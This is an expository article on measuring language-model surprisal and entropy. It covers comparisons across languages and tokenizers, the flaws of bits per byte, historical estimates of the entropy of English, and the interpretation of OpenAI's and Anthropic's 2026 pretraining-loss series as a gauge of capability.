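The amount of structure in a dataset also depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a simulated market crisis. A model given only the simulated prices may have to learn how falling prices force sales that push prices down further. If the model is also given the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the same prices can drop sharply, because the code already describes the mechanism.

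The meaning of "epiplexity" is not yet settled. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, use it both for the quantity that Finzi and colleagues defined and for the mutual information between an agent's internal state and its environment. Mutual information involves no limit on computation, so values of the two quantities can't be compared.

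## Can surprisal be compared across languages and tokenizers?

Comparing Finnish with English is harder than comparing English with shuffled English. A reversible shuffle preserves entropy, but Finnish and English texts have different entropies, and nobody knows either. Surprisal may therefore be higher on the Finnish text because the text has higher entropy or because the model predicts it less well.

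Tokenizers cause a separate problem because researchers usually report surprisal per token, and a Finnish token may cover more or less text than an English one. The same problem arises within a single language when two models use different tokenizers.

### What translations hold constant

Most comparisons between languages use parallel text, which has the same content in every language. Without it, a language could look hard only because its speakers write about less predictable subjects. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues, 2019) calls the thought behind a sentence and its translations an "intent", and compares how many bits each language's model uses to encode the same intents.

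Equal meaning does not guarantee equal entropy. Let M be the meaning and T the text that expresses it. The entropy of the two together is H(M) + H(T | M), and also H(T) + H(M | T), so

H(T) = H(M) + H(T | M) − H(M | T)

Parallel text holds only H(M), the entropy of the meaning, constant across languages. The next term, the uncertainty about the wording once the meaning is known, can still differ, and so can the last, the ambiguity that remains after reading the text. Suppose four meanings are equally likely. A language with a different sentence for each has an entropy of 2 bits per sentence. If a language instead has two equally common sentences for each meaning, its entropy is 3 bits, so even a perfect model would average one more bit of surprisal per sentence.

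Grammar can also force a translator to add information. Mielke and colleagues point out that English speakers almost always have to mark whether a noun is singular or plural, but don't have to say how they know something. If another language requires a choice between "I saw it" and "I heard about it", and the context gives no clue, the choice can add up to 1 bit to every sentence. If the context settles the matter, the extra word adds no entropy, but a weak model may still fail to predict it.

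### Tokens, bytes, characters or sentences?

Suppose two models each assign a total surprisal of 800 bits to the same 1,000-byte text. If the first model's tokenizer splits the text into 200 tokens, its average surprisal is 4 bits per token. If the second model's tokenizer splits it into 250 tokens, its average is 3.2 bits. The second model looks better per token, but both would compress the text to the same size, at 0.8 bits per byte.

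Perplexity and bits per byte can rank the same models differently. *Evaluating Dedicated Monolingual and Joint Multilingual Causal Models for Dravidian Languages* (2026) compares one multilingual model with separate models for four languages of southern India. On Telugu, the multilingual model has lower perplexity (39.70 against 42.34) but uses more bits per byte (0.409 against 0.373). These figures imply that its tokenizer split the text into about 12% more tokens than the Telugu model's did. The separate models use fewer bits per byte in all four languages, including the two where they have higher perplexity.

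Bytes and characters are fair units for comparing two models on the same text, but not for comparing languages. *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of German *Putsch* and Czech *puč*, which have the same meaning and pronunciation. If each word has a surprisal of 6 bits, that is 1 bit per character in German and 2 in Czech. Counting bytes doesn't remove the difference, because *puč* takes four bytes in UTF-8, the standard encoding, and *Putsch* takes six.

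The writing system can have a much larger effect. UTF-8 uses one byte for an English character, two for an Arabic one and three for a Chinese one, according to *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026). The *byte premium* of a language is the number of bytes it needs for a given content, relative to English. A high premium makes a language look easier, because its total surprisal is divided by more bytes. But if developers allot training data by the byte, the model also learns less of that language, because each megabyte contains less content. Chinese has the opposite scoring problem, because a text needs so few characters that its surprisal per byte is high, even though each character takes three bytes.

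*Apples to Apples?* (2026) measures these distortions with 50 small GPT-2 models, one for each combination of ten languages and five vocabulary sizes. All the models trained on translations of the same text. The table shows how closely each score followed the length of the test text:

| Score | Length | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte | Bytes | −0.94 |
| Bits per character | Characters | −0.81 |
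| Surprisal per token | Tokens | −0.93 |
| Total surprisal per sentence | Bytes | 0.14 |
| Total surprisal per sentence | Characters | −0.38 |
| Total surprisal per sentence | Tokens | −0.19 |

The strong negative correlations come largely from arithmetic, since dividing similar totals by a larger number gives a smaller result. None of the correlations for sentence totals is statistically significant, but ten languages are too few to rule out a moderate one.

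The same problem appears in BLOOM, a multilingual model whose developers published the makeup of its training data. The data contained very little Russian, yet Russian had the lowest surprisal per token of the four languages compared. The tokenizer broke the unfamiliar script into many short pieces, and each piece is easy to predict from the others, which lowers the average. Chinese had the second-largest share of the training data but the highest surprisal per byte and per character. Only total surprisal per sentence ranked the languages by their share of the training data.

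Sentence totals are therefore the best of these measures for parallel text. However, they still include both entropy and excess surprisal, and *Apples to Apples?* acknowledges that a language's total may reflect how much information its sentences carry as well as how well the model learned the language.

### Is bits per byte independent of the tokenizer?

Many papers describe bits per byte as a score that does not depend on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that this is wrong, using models that have learned nothing. An untrained network gives roughly equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, so with V tokens,

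bits per byte = tokens per byte × log₂ V

If the vocabulary consists of the 256 single bytes, the untrained model scores 8 bits per byte. If it has 65,536 tokens that average four bytes each in the text, the model scores 16 bits per token, or 4 bits per byte. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that the vocabulary size with the lowest score was about 24,000 tokens for English web text, 504 for Hindi, and about 117,000 for Russian.

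In these cases, only the tokenizer has learned anything. Developers build its vocabulary from strings that are frequent in real text, so even random tokens look more like language than random bytes do. Bits per byte correctly measures the excess surprisal of the tokenizer and network together, so it is a mistake to attribute all of it to the network.

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no score for comparing models with different tokenizers can meet three conditions at once: only the true distribution gets the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and all untrained models tie. The conditions conflict when the true distribution exactly matches one tokenizer's untrained model. That model must get the best score, but an untrained model with another tokenizer makes different predictions about the same text, so it must score worse. Bits per byte meets the first two conditions but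 not the third.

A lower score is also weak evidence that a tokenizer produces a more useful model. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined a network that other researchers had trained on the same documents with each of 85 tokenizers. Across four tests of grammar, mathematics and programming, the correlation between bits per byte and the test score ranged from +0.02 to −0.30. One reason is that total surprisal depends partly on how well the model predicts the expected form of an answer, which multiple-choice accuracy does not measure.

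### From morphology to vocabulary size

Cotterell and colleagues made one of the first careful comparisons across languages. They trained two kinds of model on Europarl speeches in 21 languages, splitting the aligned passages into the same training and test sets for every language. The models were an n-gram model that could spell out rare words and an LSTM that predicted single characters. Both had to predict unfamiliar words rather than skip them, which matters because some languages have many more rare words than others.

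Their score was *bits per English character*, the total bits for a text divided by the number of characters in its English version. Every language has the same divisor, so the ranking is the same as for total bits. On this score, the LSTM needed 0.92 bits for French and 0.85 for English, so French was harder. Dividing by the number of French characters instead gives 0.78 bits, which makes French look easier only because it takes more characters to say the same thing.

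English and Danish had the lowest score, 0.85, and Hungarian had the highest, 1.09. The scores rose with the richness of a language's inflection, the changes in word form that mark things like tense and case. Cotterell and colleagues measured this richness by counting the grammatical categories a language distinguishes, which gave 6 for English and 198 for Finnish. The rank correlation between this count and the LSTM's score was 0.59. When they replaced every word with its dictionary form, so that "books" became "book", the correlation fell to −0.13 and was no longer significant. The Finnish score dropped from 1.05 to 0.79, slightly below the English score.

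This shows that inflection accounted for much of the difference, but not why. Replacing words with their dictionary forms is irreversible and can lower entropy. Cotterell and colleagues left open whether the endings carried information that no model could have predicted, or whether the models failed to predict endings that were predictable.

A year later, Mielke and colleagues extended the comparison to 69 languages. They kept the 21 Europarl languages and added 106 Bibles in 62 languages, 14 of which were already in Europarl. The Bibles shared almost 26,000 verses. This time the models were recurrent networks that predicted either characters or subwords.

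Large collections of translations have gaps, and simple averages can then mislead. Suppose language A needs 10 and 20 bits for two sentences and has no translation of a third, longer one. Language B has no translation of the first sentence and needs 22 and 44 bits for the others. Their averages are 15 and 33 bits, yet on the only sentence they share, B needs just 10% more. Mielke and colleagues dealt with this by estimating the size of each intent and the difficulty of each language together:

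yᵢⱼ = nᵢ × exp(dⱼ) × exp(εᵢⱼ)

Here yᵢⱼ is the surprisal of sentence i in language j, nᵢ is the amount of content in the intent, dⱼ is the difficulty of the language, and εᵢⱼ is random variation. In the example, the difference in difficulty between B and A is about 0.095, because exp(0.095) is 1.1. In the main version, the random variation shrinks for longer sentences, where a translator's individual choices tend to average out. The method fills gaps only in the test text, so the language models still had to train on complete parallel text to ensure that they all learned from the same content.

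The earlier result did not replicate on the 21 Europarl languages, where the correlation between inflection and the new difficulty estimates was only about 0.1 and far from significant. Finnish was much easier for the new models, probably because they were better tuned. If a better model can remove the difference, at least part of it must have been excess surprisal in the old model. Word-order type and the average distance between grammatically related words did not reliably predict difficulty either.

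Simpler statistics predicted difficulty better. On the Bibles, the number of different words in a language's training text strongly predicted difficulty for the subword models (p < 10⁻¹¹), and the length of the test text in characters predicted it for the character models. Mayer Martins and colleagues later found that vocabulary statistics also predict surprisal per token in their ten languages, but neither study separates entropy from learning.

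Mielke and colleagues suggest that the Bibles were too small for the subword models to learn all the units of a language with many words. If so, the difference is due to a shortage of data and should shrink with more text. Inflection may still make a language harder to learn by increasing its number of words. Languages with richer inflection have more word forms, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.69 in Europarl.

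### Does the choice of translation matter?

Some languages have several Bible translations, so we can check how much translation style affects estimated difficulty. For the subword models, the estimated difficulties of all 106 Bibles had a standard deviation of 0.076. Among the 11 German Bibles alone, it was about 0.05, or roughly 5% in bits. Mielke and colleagues conclude that style accounts for less than half the variance, but that is still enough to change the order of languages with similar scores.

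Translated text also differs from text that people write in their own language. Translators are often said to simplify, which could make a translation easier to predict. Consistent with this, Mielke and colleagues first found that original sentences needed about 2.7% more bits than translated ones, but their models had trained mostly on translations. When they trained models on equal amounts of both, the difference practically vanished.

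The mismatch also works in the other direction. In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026), English models trained on text translated into English always had higher perplexity than models trained on original English, and the size of the gap depended on the source language. The gap was largest on web text from the same collection as the original English training data, so part of it reflects similarity between training and test text.

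Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, tested how much wording could change a comparison between languages. They used about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four German versions. Two were independent translations, and the other two were paraphrases of them, reworded as much as possible. For 47% of the sentences, English had higher surprisal per token than some of the German versions and lower than others, so the choice of version decided which language looked easier.

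Averaging removed the conflict as long as each set of German versions stayed together. English averaged 6.91 nats per token, and the four German sets averaged between 6.43 and 6.64. But when Poelman and de Lhoneux took the easiest German version of every sentence, the German average fell to 5.89, and when they took the hardest, it rose to 7.23, so English could come out harder or easier than German depending on which versions they used.

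No one would choose a test set this way, so the result exaggerates the danger of an ordinary parallel corpus. *Apples to Apples?* repeats the comparison with only the two independent translations. By total surprisal per sentence, English was easier than German even against a set made of the easier translation of each sentence. The rankings were unstable with up to 100 sentences and settled at around 500. (Per token, Poelman and de Lhoneux had found German easier in all four of their original sets, though with other models.)

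A large sample averages out chance differences in wording, but not a consistent difference between languages. If German translators regularly have more ways to phrase the same thing than English writers do, the uncertainty about wording stays higher for German however many sentences the test contains.

### Are some languages harder, or do models see less of them?

*Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) brought inflection back into the debate. It compared agglutinative languages, such as Turkish, which build words from many parts that each carry one meaning, with fusional languages, such as Spanish, which tend to pack several meanings into one ending. In 1,989 models covering 252 languages, the type of language helped to predict perplexity even when the models had trained on the same number of tokens. Multilingual models also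 did worse on agglutinative languages in tests of reasoning and other tasks.

Arnett and Bergen considered three explanations:

- *Tokenizers may cut words in the wrong places.* In 22 languages, they checked how often a cut fell on a chosen boundary between word parts, as in "book" and "s". It did so more often in agglutinative languages (66%) than in fusional ones (53%), the reverse of what this explanation requires.
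- *Tokenizers may use their vocabulary less efficiently.* Agglutinative texts needed 3.5% more tokens, but the number of tokens did not correlate with perplexity. How evenly a text used its vocabulary explained only a small part of the gap.
- *Models may have had less data than it seemed.* In another set of models, covering 154 languages, the developers had scaled the training text by each language's byte premium. A language that needs three times as many bytes as English got three times as many. The average perplexity was 144 for agglutinative languages and 133 for fusional ones, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.077).

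They concluded that the size of the training data, properly measured, explains the gap, and that no language is harder to learn because of its word structure. The evidence for this is weak. A gap that isn't significant may still exist, and here the perplexity of agglutinative languages was still about 8% higher. (The reported test statistic, 1.18, actually corresponds to p ≈ 0.24 in an ordinary two-sided test.)

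Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, add that the models with scaled data also had larger vocabularies, different training text and a different selection of languages, and that only three languages appeared in all three tests. Any of these changes could have narrowed the gap. They also object to comparing perplexities between models that differ in both tokenizer and test text, because the texts follow different distributions even if they are translations of each other.

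They propose a cleaner test of the data explanation. For each language, researchers would train two models that differ only in the amount of data, one on a fixed number of bytes and the other on that number times the byte premium. Both models would score the same text with the same tokenizer. Subtracting one model's surprisal from the other's would cancel the entropy and show how much excess surprisal the additional data had removed.

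Poelman and colleagues also suggest their own reason for the gap. In Europarl, they counted how many different tokens can follow a given token inside a word. The average was 2.1 for English and 7.1 for Finnish, and the three agglutinative languages had the highest values of the 21 languages. They argue that when more tokens can come next, with more even probabilities, a model must have higher perplexity. This is plausible, but they did not test it against the perplexities of actual models. The explanation is also more about the text than about learning, since uncertainty about what follows a token is close to 2-local entropy, which includes the text's own randomness.

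Shani and colleagues review this literature and conclude that gaps between languages rarely come from the languages themselves. They note that the gaps often shrink when researchers equalize how text is split and encoded and the amount of training content. This is good evidence that engineering choices cause part of the disparity, but not that they cause all of it. The size of the remainder depends on the unit of measurement. They recommend scores per character or byte as more robust than perplexity, but these are among the scores that closely followed text length in *Apples to Apples?*.

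### One text, many tokenizations

Bits per byte also leaves out some of the probability that a model gives to a text. A tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows others. "Cats" could be a single token, or *cat* and *s*, or four separate letters. If every piece were in the vocabulary, there would be 8 ways to split this word, and the number doubles with each additional letter. The model's probability for the text is the sum over all of them:

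q(text) = Σ q(tokenization)

Researchers normally score only the *canonical* tokenization, the one the tokenizer produces. This omits the probability of the string's other tokenizations, so it understates the string's total probability and overstates its surprisal. If a word's canonical tokenization has a probability of 0.0100 and its other tokenizations add up to 0.0005, the usual score is 6.64 bits, but the correct surprisal is 6.57 bits.

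*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) describes the same loss in terms of how a model distributes probability. A network gives some probability to every sequence of tokens, including those its tokenizer would never produce, so the canonical probabilities of all possible texts sum to less than 1. The score is still a valid upper bound on entropy, but it is slightly looser than the model could provide.

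Nobody can compute the full sum for long texts. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing it is #P-hard, so an efficient exact method almost certainly doesn't exist. Researchers instead sample some tokenizations and weight them to estimate the total. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) did this in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* and found that the usual score was off by no more than 0.5% in most cases. For the 800-bit text, that is at most 4 bits, or 0.004 bits per byte. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* also finds that the canonical probability is usually close to the estimated total.

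*Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) cites work in which using the remaining tokenizations improved a model's answers to questions, but the correction is normally too small to matter for measuring surprisal. Chirkova and colleagues found a larger gap in text with long, complex words, so the usual score may be slightly unfair to languages such as Finnish and Turkish. Models that predict single characters avoid the problem because they can split a text in only one way. Mielke and colleagues scored only canonical tokenizations in their subword models, but the typical error of half a percent is far smaller than the variation in difficulty between the Bibles, which had a standard deviation of about 8%.

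## How low can surprisal on real text go, and what do falling values show?

On average, no model's surprisal on a natural text can fall below the text's entropy, but nobody knows what that entropy is. Estimates for English mostly lie between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. We can still compare two models' surprisal on the same text without knowing its entropy, and OpenAI and Anthropic did this in late 2026 to chart several years of progress.

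### Guessing and gambling

Shannon first estimated the entropy of English from letter statistics, which gave about 2.3 bits per letter for patterns of up to eight letters. Tables for longer patterns would have been too large, so in 1951 he used people's knowledge of English instead. A player saw the preceding text and guessed the next character (one of 26 letters or a space) until the guess was right, and Shannon counted the guesses.

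In Shannon's guessing game, the first guess at the next character was right 80% of the time and the second another 7% when the guesser could see the previous 100 characters. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* reprints these frequencies, along with the lower and upper bounds on entropy that Shannon's formulas derive from them, 0.65 and 1.24 bits per character.

Shannon's guessing game gives two bounds on entropy instead of an exact value because players only rank the letters. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that players give their best prediction but not its probability. Suppose a player needs one guess for three quarters of the letters and two guesses for the rest. If every letter is a three-to-one choice between two candidates, the entropy is 0.81 bits per letter. If half the letters are certain and the other half are even choices between two candidates,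 it is 0.5 bits. The guess counts are the same in both cases. Shannon's upper bound would be exact if every letter had the same spread of probabilities, and the lower bound would be exact if every letter were an even choice among some number of candidates.

The upper bound holds even for a bad player. An identical twin who made the same guesses could turn the counts back into the text, so the counts have the same entropy as the text. But the lower bound requires a perfect player. Someone who didn't recognize the digits of π would need each number of guesses from one to ten equally often, and the formula would give a lower bound of 3.3 bits per digit, even though a short program can predict the sequence without error.

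The sample was also small, with only 100 guessed characters, and smoothing its frequencies raises the upper bound from 1.24 to 1.43 bits.

In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King asked players to bet, which forces them to put a number on each letter. The player divides a stake among the 27 characters, and the bank pays 27 times whatever was on the right one. If a stake of 1 grows to W after n characters, then

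average surprisal = log₂ 27 − (log₂ W)/n

because the fractions bet on each character act as probabilities. According to Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, Cover and King reached 1.25 bits per character on the text that Shannon had used. At that rate, the stake grows about elevenfold with every character. The result is the cross-entropy of a human model, so it is an upper bound too, and it gives no hint of how much a better gambler could win.

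### Extrapolating from compressors

Compressors also give upper bounds on entropy, which usually fall as the compressor reads more text. In *Entropy estimation of symbol sequences* (1996), Schürmann and Grassberger proposed a scaling law for estimating the limit of these bounds and applied it to written English. They observed that an estimate of entropy also measures how well someone has understood the structure of the sequence.

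An entropy estimate can depend more on the extrapolation than on the measurement. *Data Compression and Entropy Estimates by Non-sequential Recursive Pair Substitution* (Grassberger, 2002) measured about 1.82 bits per character on books from Project Gutenberg and extrapolated to about 0.8 for an infinitely long text, a reduction of more than half.

Such an estimate depends on the curve used to fit the data. Suppose a compressor needs 2.4, 2.1 and 1.9 bits per character after processing 1, 10 and 100 million characters. If the excess over entropy shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in text, the entropy is 1.5 bits per character. If the excess is instead inversely proportional to the square of the logarithm of the number of characters, the entropy is about 1.27 bits. Both curves match all three measurements to the nearest tenth of a bit.

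Entropy also varies between texts. *Computing Entropy Rate Of Symbol Sources & A Distribution-free Limit Theorem* (2014) used the same algorithm to estimate 1.05 bits per letter for the King James Bible and 1.25 for Shakespeare.

Language models tighten the upper bounds. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a cross-entropy of 2.56 nats (3.7 bits) per token. At three to four characters per token, this is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, close to Shannon's figures. On Greene's sample of 2026 news, Qwen3-14B reached 0.60 bits per byte, below both Shannon's lower bound and Grassberger's extrapolation. The texts differ, so this result doesn't refute either estimate, but neither can be a lower limit for English in general.

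Shannon may also have used too little context. He took his results to show that entropy levels off after about 100 characters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) repeated the game with language models and found structure in English over much longer distances.

### The constant in a scaling law

Researchers can also estimate the floor from scaling laws. The formula that Pandey fitted to artificial grammars, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which fitted it to the losses of over 400 models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text. Researchers often call E the irreducible loss and treat it as the entropy of the text. The 2022 fit put E at 1.69 nats per token.

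Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for most of those runs from a published chart, fitted the same formula again and got 1.82. The difference between the two values is large relative to Chinchilla's excess surprisal, which is the model's loss minus the fitted value. That excess is about 0.25 nats per token by the first fit and about 0.16 by the second.

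Each value of E is the limit predicted for one family of models, assuming the formula holds far beyond the sizes that anyone has trained. A better design might go lower, so neither value is a bound. Even if the limit is right for every practical model, it includes any structure that takes too much computation to find, so it is closer to time-bounded entropy than to entropy. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts how fast the excess shrinks but not the level it shrinks toward, so researchers still have to estimate that level by fitting a curve.

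### OpenAI's figures

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the average surprisal of the company's base models on a fixed, held-out sample of OpenAI's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Base models have finished pretraining on a large body of text but have had no further training. Pachocki hoped that developers would use the measure to set shared limits on AI development.

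GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 nats per token, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the latest models below 0.8, which correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and below 2.3. The chart labels the score "log-perplexity", and *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the score uses natural logarithms.

The text's entropy is the same for every model, so apart from measurement error, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 nats is all a fall in excess surprisal. But without knowing the entropy, we can't say what share of the excess the newer models have removed.

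This matters for judging how hard an improvement was. Suppose a score falls from 0.90 to 0.78. Under the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, ten times as much computation removes about 30% of the excess. The table shows what the fall would mean for three possible entropies of the code:

| Assumed entropy (nats per token) | Excess before and after | Share of excess removed | Equivalent increase in computation |
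|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.70 and 0.58 | 17% | 3.4 times |
| 0.5 | 0.40 and 0.28 | 30% | 10 times |
| 0.7 | 0.20 and 0.08 | 60% | about 390 times |

OpenAI's code may not follow these exponents, but under any power law, a small fall in surprisal near the floor would still take an enormous effort. Nobody knows how close the models are to that floor.

A change of tokenizer could also distort the series. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the chart may not correct for the tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the code into 3% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.94 instead of 0.91. That increase would hide more than a year of progress at the rate before 2026. Reporting bits per byte would avoid this error.

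### Why did the decline speed up?

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the series for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Surprisal fell by about 0.022 nats per token a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, surprisal fell more in nine months of 2026 than in the previous three years. The fit leaves out an unreleased model with even lower surprisal.

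The exact ratio is uncertain. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts it between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The data cover only 13 models, which don't lie neatly on two lines. Much of the early decline came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As Mowshowitz points out, little then changed up to GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4.

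GPT-4.5, a larger model, is an exception. It scored about 0.876 in early 2025, and some later releases scored worse. The series includes only models that OpenAI chose to release, so the company may have been able to train a better predictor even when the scores were flat.

A comment in *gw's Shortform* (2026) proposes an explanation specific to OpenAI. It suggests that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. The comment cites OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. The timing fits the breakpoint well. gw doesn't claim certainty, but considers this the leading explanation.

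The alternative is a lasting acceleration, perhaps because AI systems now help with AI research. If the cause is a backlog, the decline should slow once OpenAI has caught up, whereas help from AI should keep it fast or make it faster. Less than a year of data after the break is too little to tell which explanation is right.

Raschka would like to see the same scores plotted against the computation used in training. This would show how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods, which a plot against release dates mixes together. Computation alone is unlikely to explain recent progress across the industry. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, some far fewer, and that people tend to overestimate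 the figure.

### Could the test text be misleading?

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges using little held-out text. A small sample makes each model's surprisal uncertain. It affects the differences between models less, because an unusually hard passage raises surprisal for all of them. But a small sample may also cover few kinds of code, and a model that happened to improve on those kinds would look better than it is.

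Ord's related criticism is that recent models train more heavily on code, so their scores may have improved more on code than on other text. The fall in excess surprisal on the test set would then be real, but it would be little evidence of better prediction in general.

The best evidence on this point comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) tested 19 of them on three mixtures of text, one each of web pages, code and miscellaneous material. Scores on the three mixtures correlated strongly, more so than scores on individual datasets, and the choice of mixture made little difference to the main result. This weakens Ord's criticism, though OpenAI's training mixture may have changed more than those of the open-weight developers.

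Contamination, the presence of test text in the training data, is a more serious risk because it can lower surprisal even when the model is no better at predicting new text. If a model that would otherwise average 0.90 nats per token has memorized 5% of the test tokens, and those tokens are about as hard to predict as the rest, its score drops to 0.855, which is equivalent to about two years of progress at OpenAI's earlier rate.

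Keeping the test files out of training doesn't fully solve this, because programmers copy code between files and keep many versions of the same file. A newer model's training data may also cover programming libraries that are too recent to appear in an older model's data. The newer model will then be better at predicting code that uses those libraries. This reflects real knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the model learns more from the same data. Ivanov used only text from after every model's training data ended, which rules out direct copying of the test text, although the newest models still benefit from more recent knowledge.

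### What reinforcement learning changes

Anthropic responded in December 2026 with its own series, which runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's surprisal also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Before 2026, Anthropic's scores had kept falling while OpenAI's were fairly flat. This difference somewhat supports gw's explanation, because a backlog at OpenAI would produce a sharper break there than elsewhere.

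The two companies tested their models on different code, so their surprisal levels can't be compared. The Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that only the slopes can be compared, but these also depend on the tokenizer and the code. If one company's tokens cover more text, its slope in nats per token will be steeper for the same improvement in compression, and very repetitive code leaves less excess to remove. The ratio between a company's own slopes before and after a break is a safer comparison, as long as its tokenizer hasn't changed.

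In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. Its main drawback is that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for results such as working code or correct solutions to science problems.

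The comparison in oaoage's report shows how much this omits. The capability scores come from an index that Anthropic computes:

| Model | Surprisal of the base model (nats per token) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before they answer. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same surprisal, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts the test code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal surprisal, but their scores are 130, 133 and 140.

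Scoring the finished models instead wouldn't solve the problem, because reinforcement learning can make a model more useful but worse at predicting ordinary text. It rewards answers that work, regardless of how often people would have written them.

Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer could make the number worse without making the model weaker. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), adjusting the training method could achieve this at almost no cost. Ivanov gives an extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its surprisal is infinite on any text that contains a Z, but the model could be arbitrarily capable. (The third drawback concerns the effects of a limit on pretraining rather than the measurement.)

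Surprisal and capability can also follow different trends over time. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, began rising about twice as fast in 2024. Anthropic's scores did so only in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links the general acceleration to reasoning models, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, which all came within a few months of one another. The surprisal of OpenAI's models barely changed during that period.

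In 2026, by contrast, the surprisal of OpenAI's models fell much faster, but neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR shows a matching speedup. Techkoll describes a possible explanation from METR researchers, that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that reasons well over a long answer can outperform one that predicts text better but reasons less well. On this account, the balance between the two abilities has varied among OpenAI's models, so neither measure alone tracks their progress. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that has had less review than its reports.

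### How well does surprisal predict benchmark scores?

The relation between compression and benchmark scores looked much simpler before reasoning models became common. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang and colleagues tested about 30 base models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics, and measured how well each model compressed recently collected text from the same areas. In each area, the average benchmark score rose almost linearly as bits per character fell, with a correlation of around −0.95.

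The models came from many organizations and differed greatly in size, which helps to produce a strong correlation because a large model with plenty of training data tends to be better at both prediction and benchmarks. The correlation can disappear when models differ in some other way. Schaeffer and Koyejo found hardly any correlation among models that differed only in their tokenizers. Testing base models also left out most of the effect of reinforcement learning.

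Ivanov's regression includes this effect. It uses the 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicts each finished model's score on Epoch's index from two quantities:

score = a + b × (surprisal of the base model) + c × (release date)

Ivanov first adjusted surprisal for differences between tokenizers. The formula fits well (R² = 0.90). The coefficient c is 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), so if two models have equally good base models, the one released a year later would score about 7 points higher. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives Ivanov's main result, that models at fixed surprisal improve 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%).

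The regression doesn't establish that better pretraining accounts for the other 48%. The release date is a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months, including reinforcement learning, the length of the models' answers and perhaps training on material that resembles the benchmarks. Surprisal also tends to fall over time, so its effect is harder to separate from that of the date in a sample of 19. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading closed models.

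Average surprisal per token may also barely change when a model gains an important ability. Suppose a 1,000-token function works only if one particular token is right. Raising that token's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the total surprisal by 2.2 nats, or 0.0022 nats per token, but may turn a failing program into a working one. A model could lower its average by the same amount by learning where OpenAI's programmers usually put blank lines. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of surprisal.
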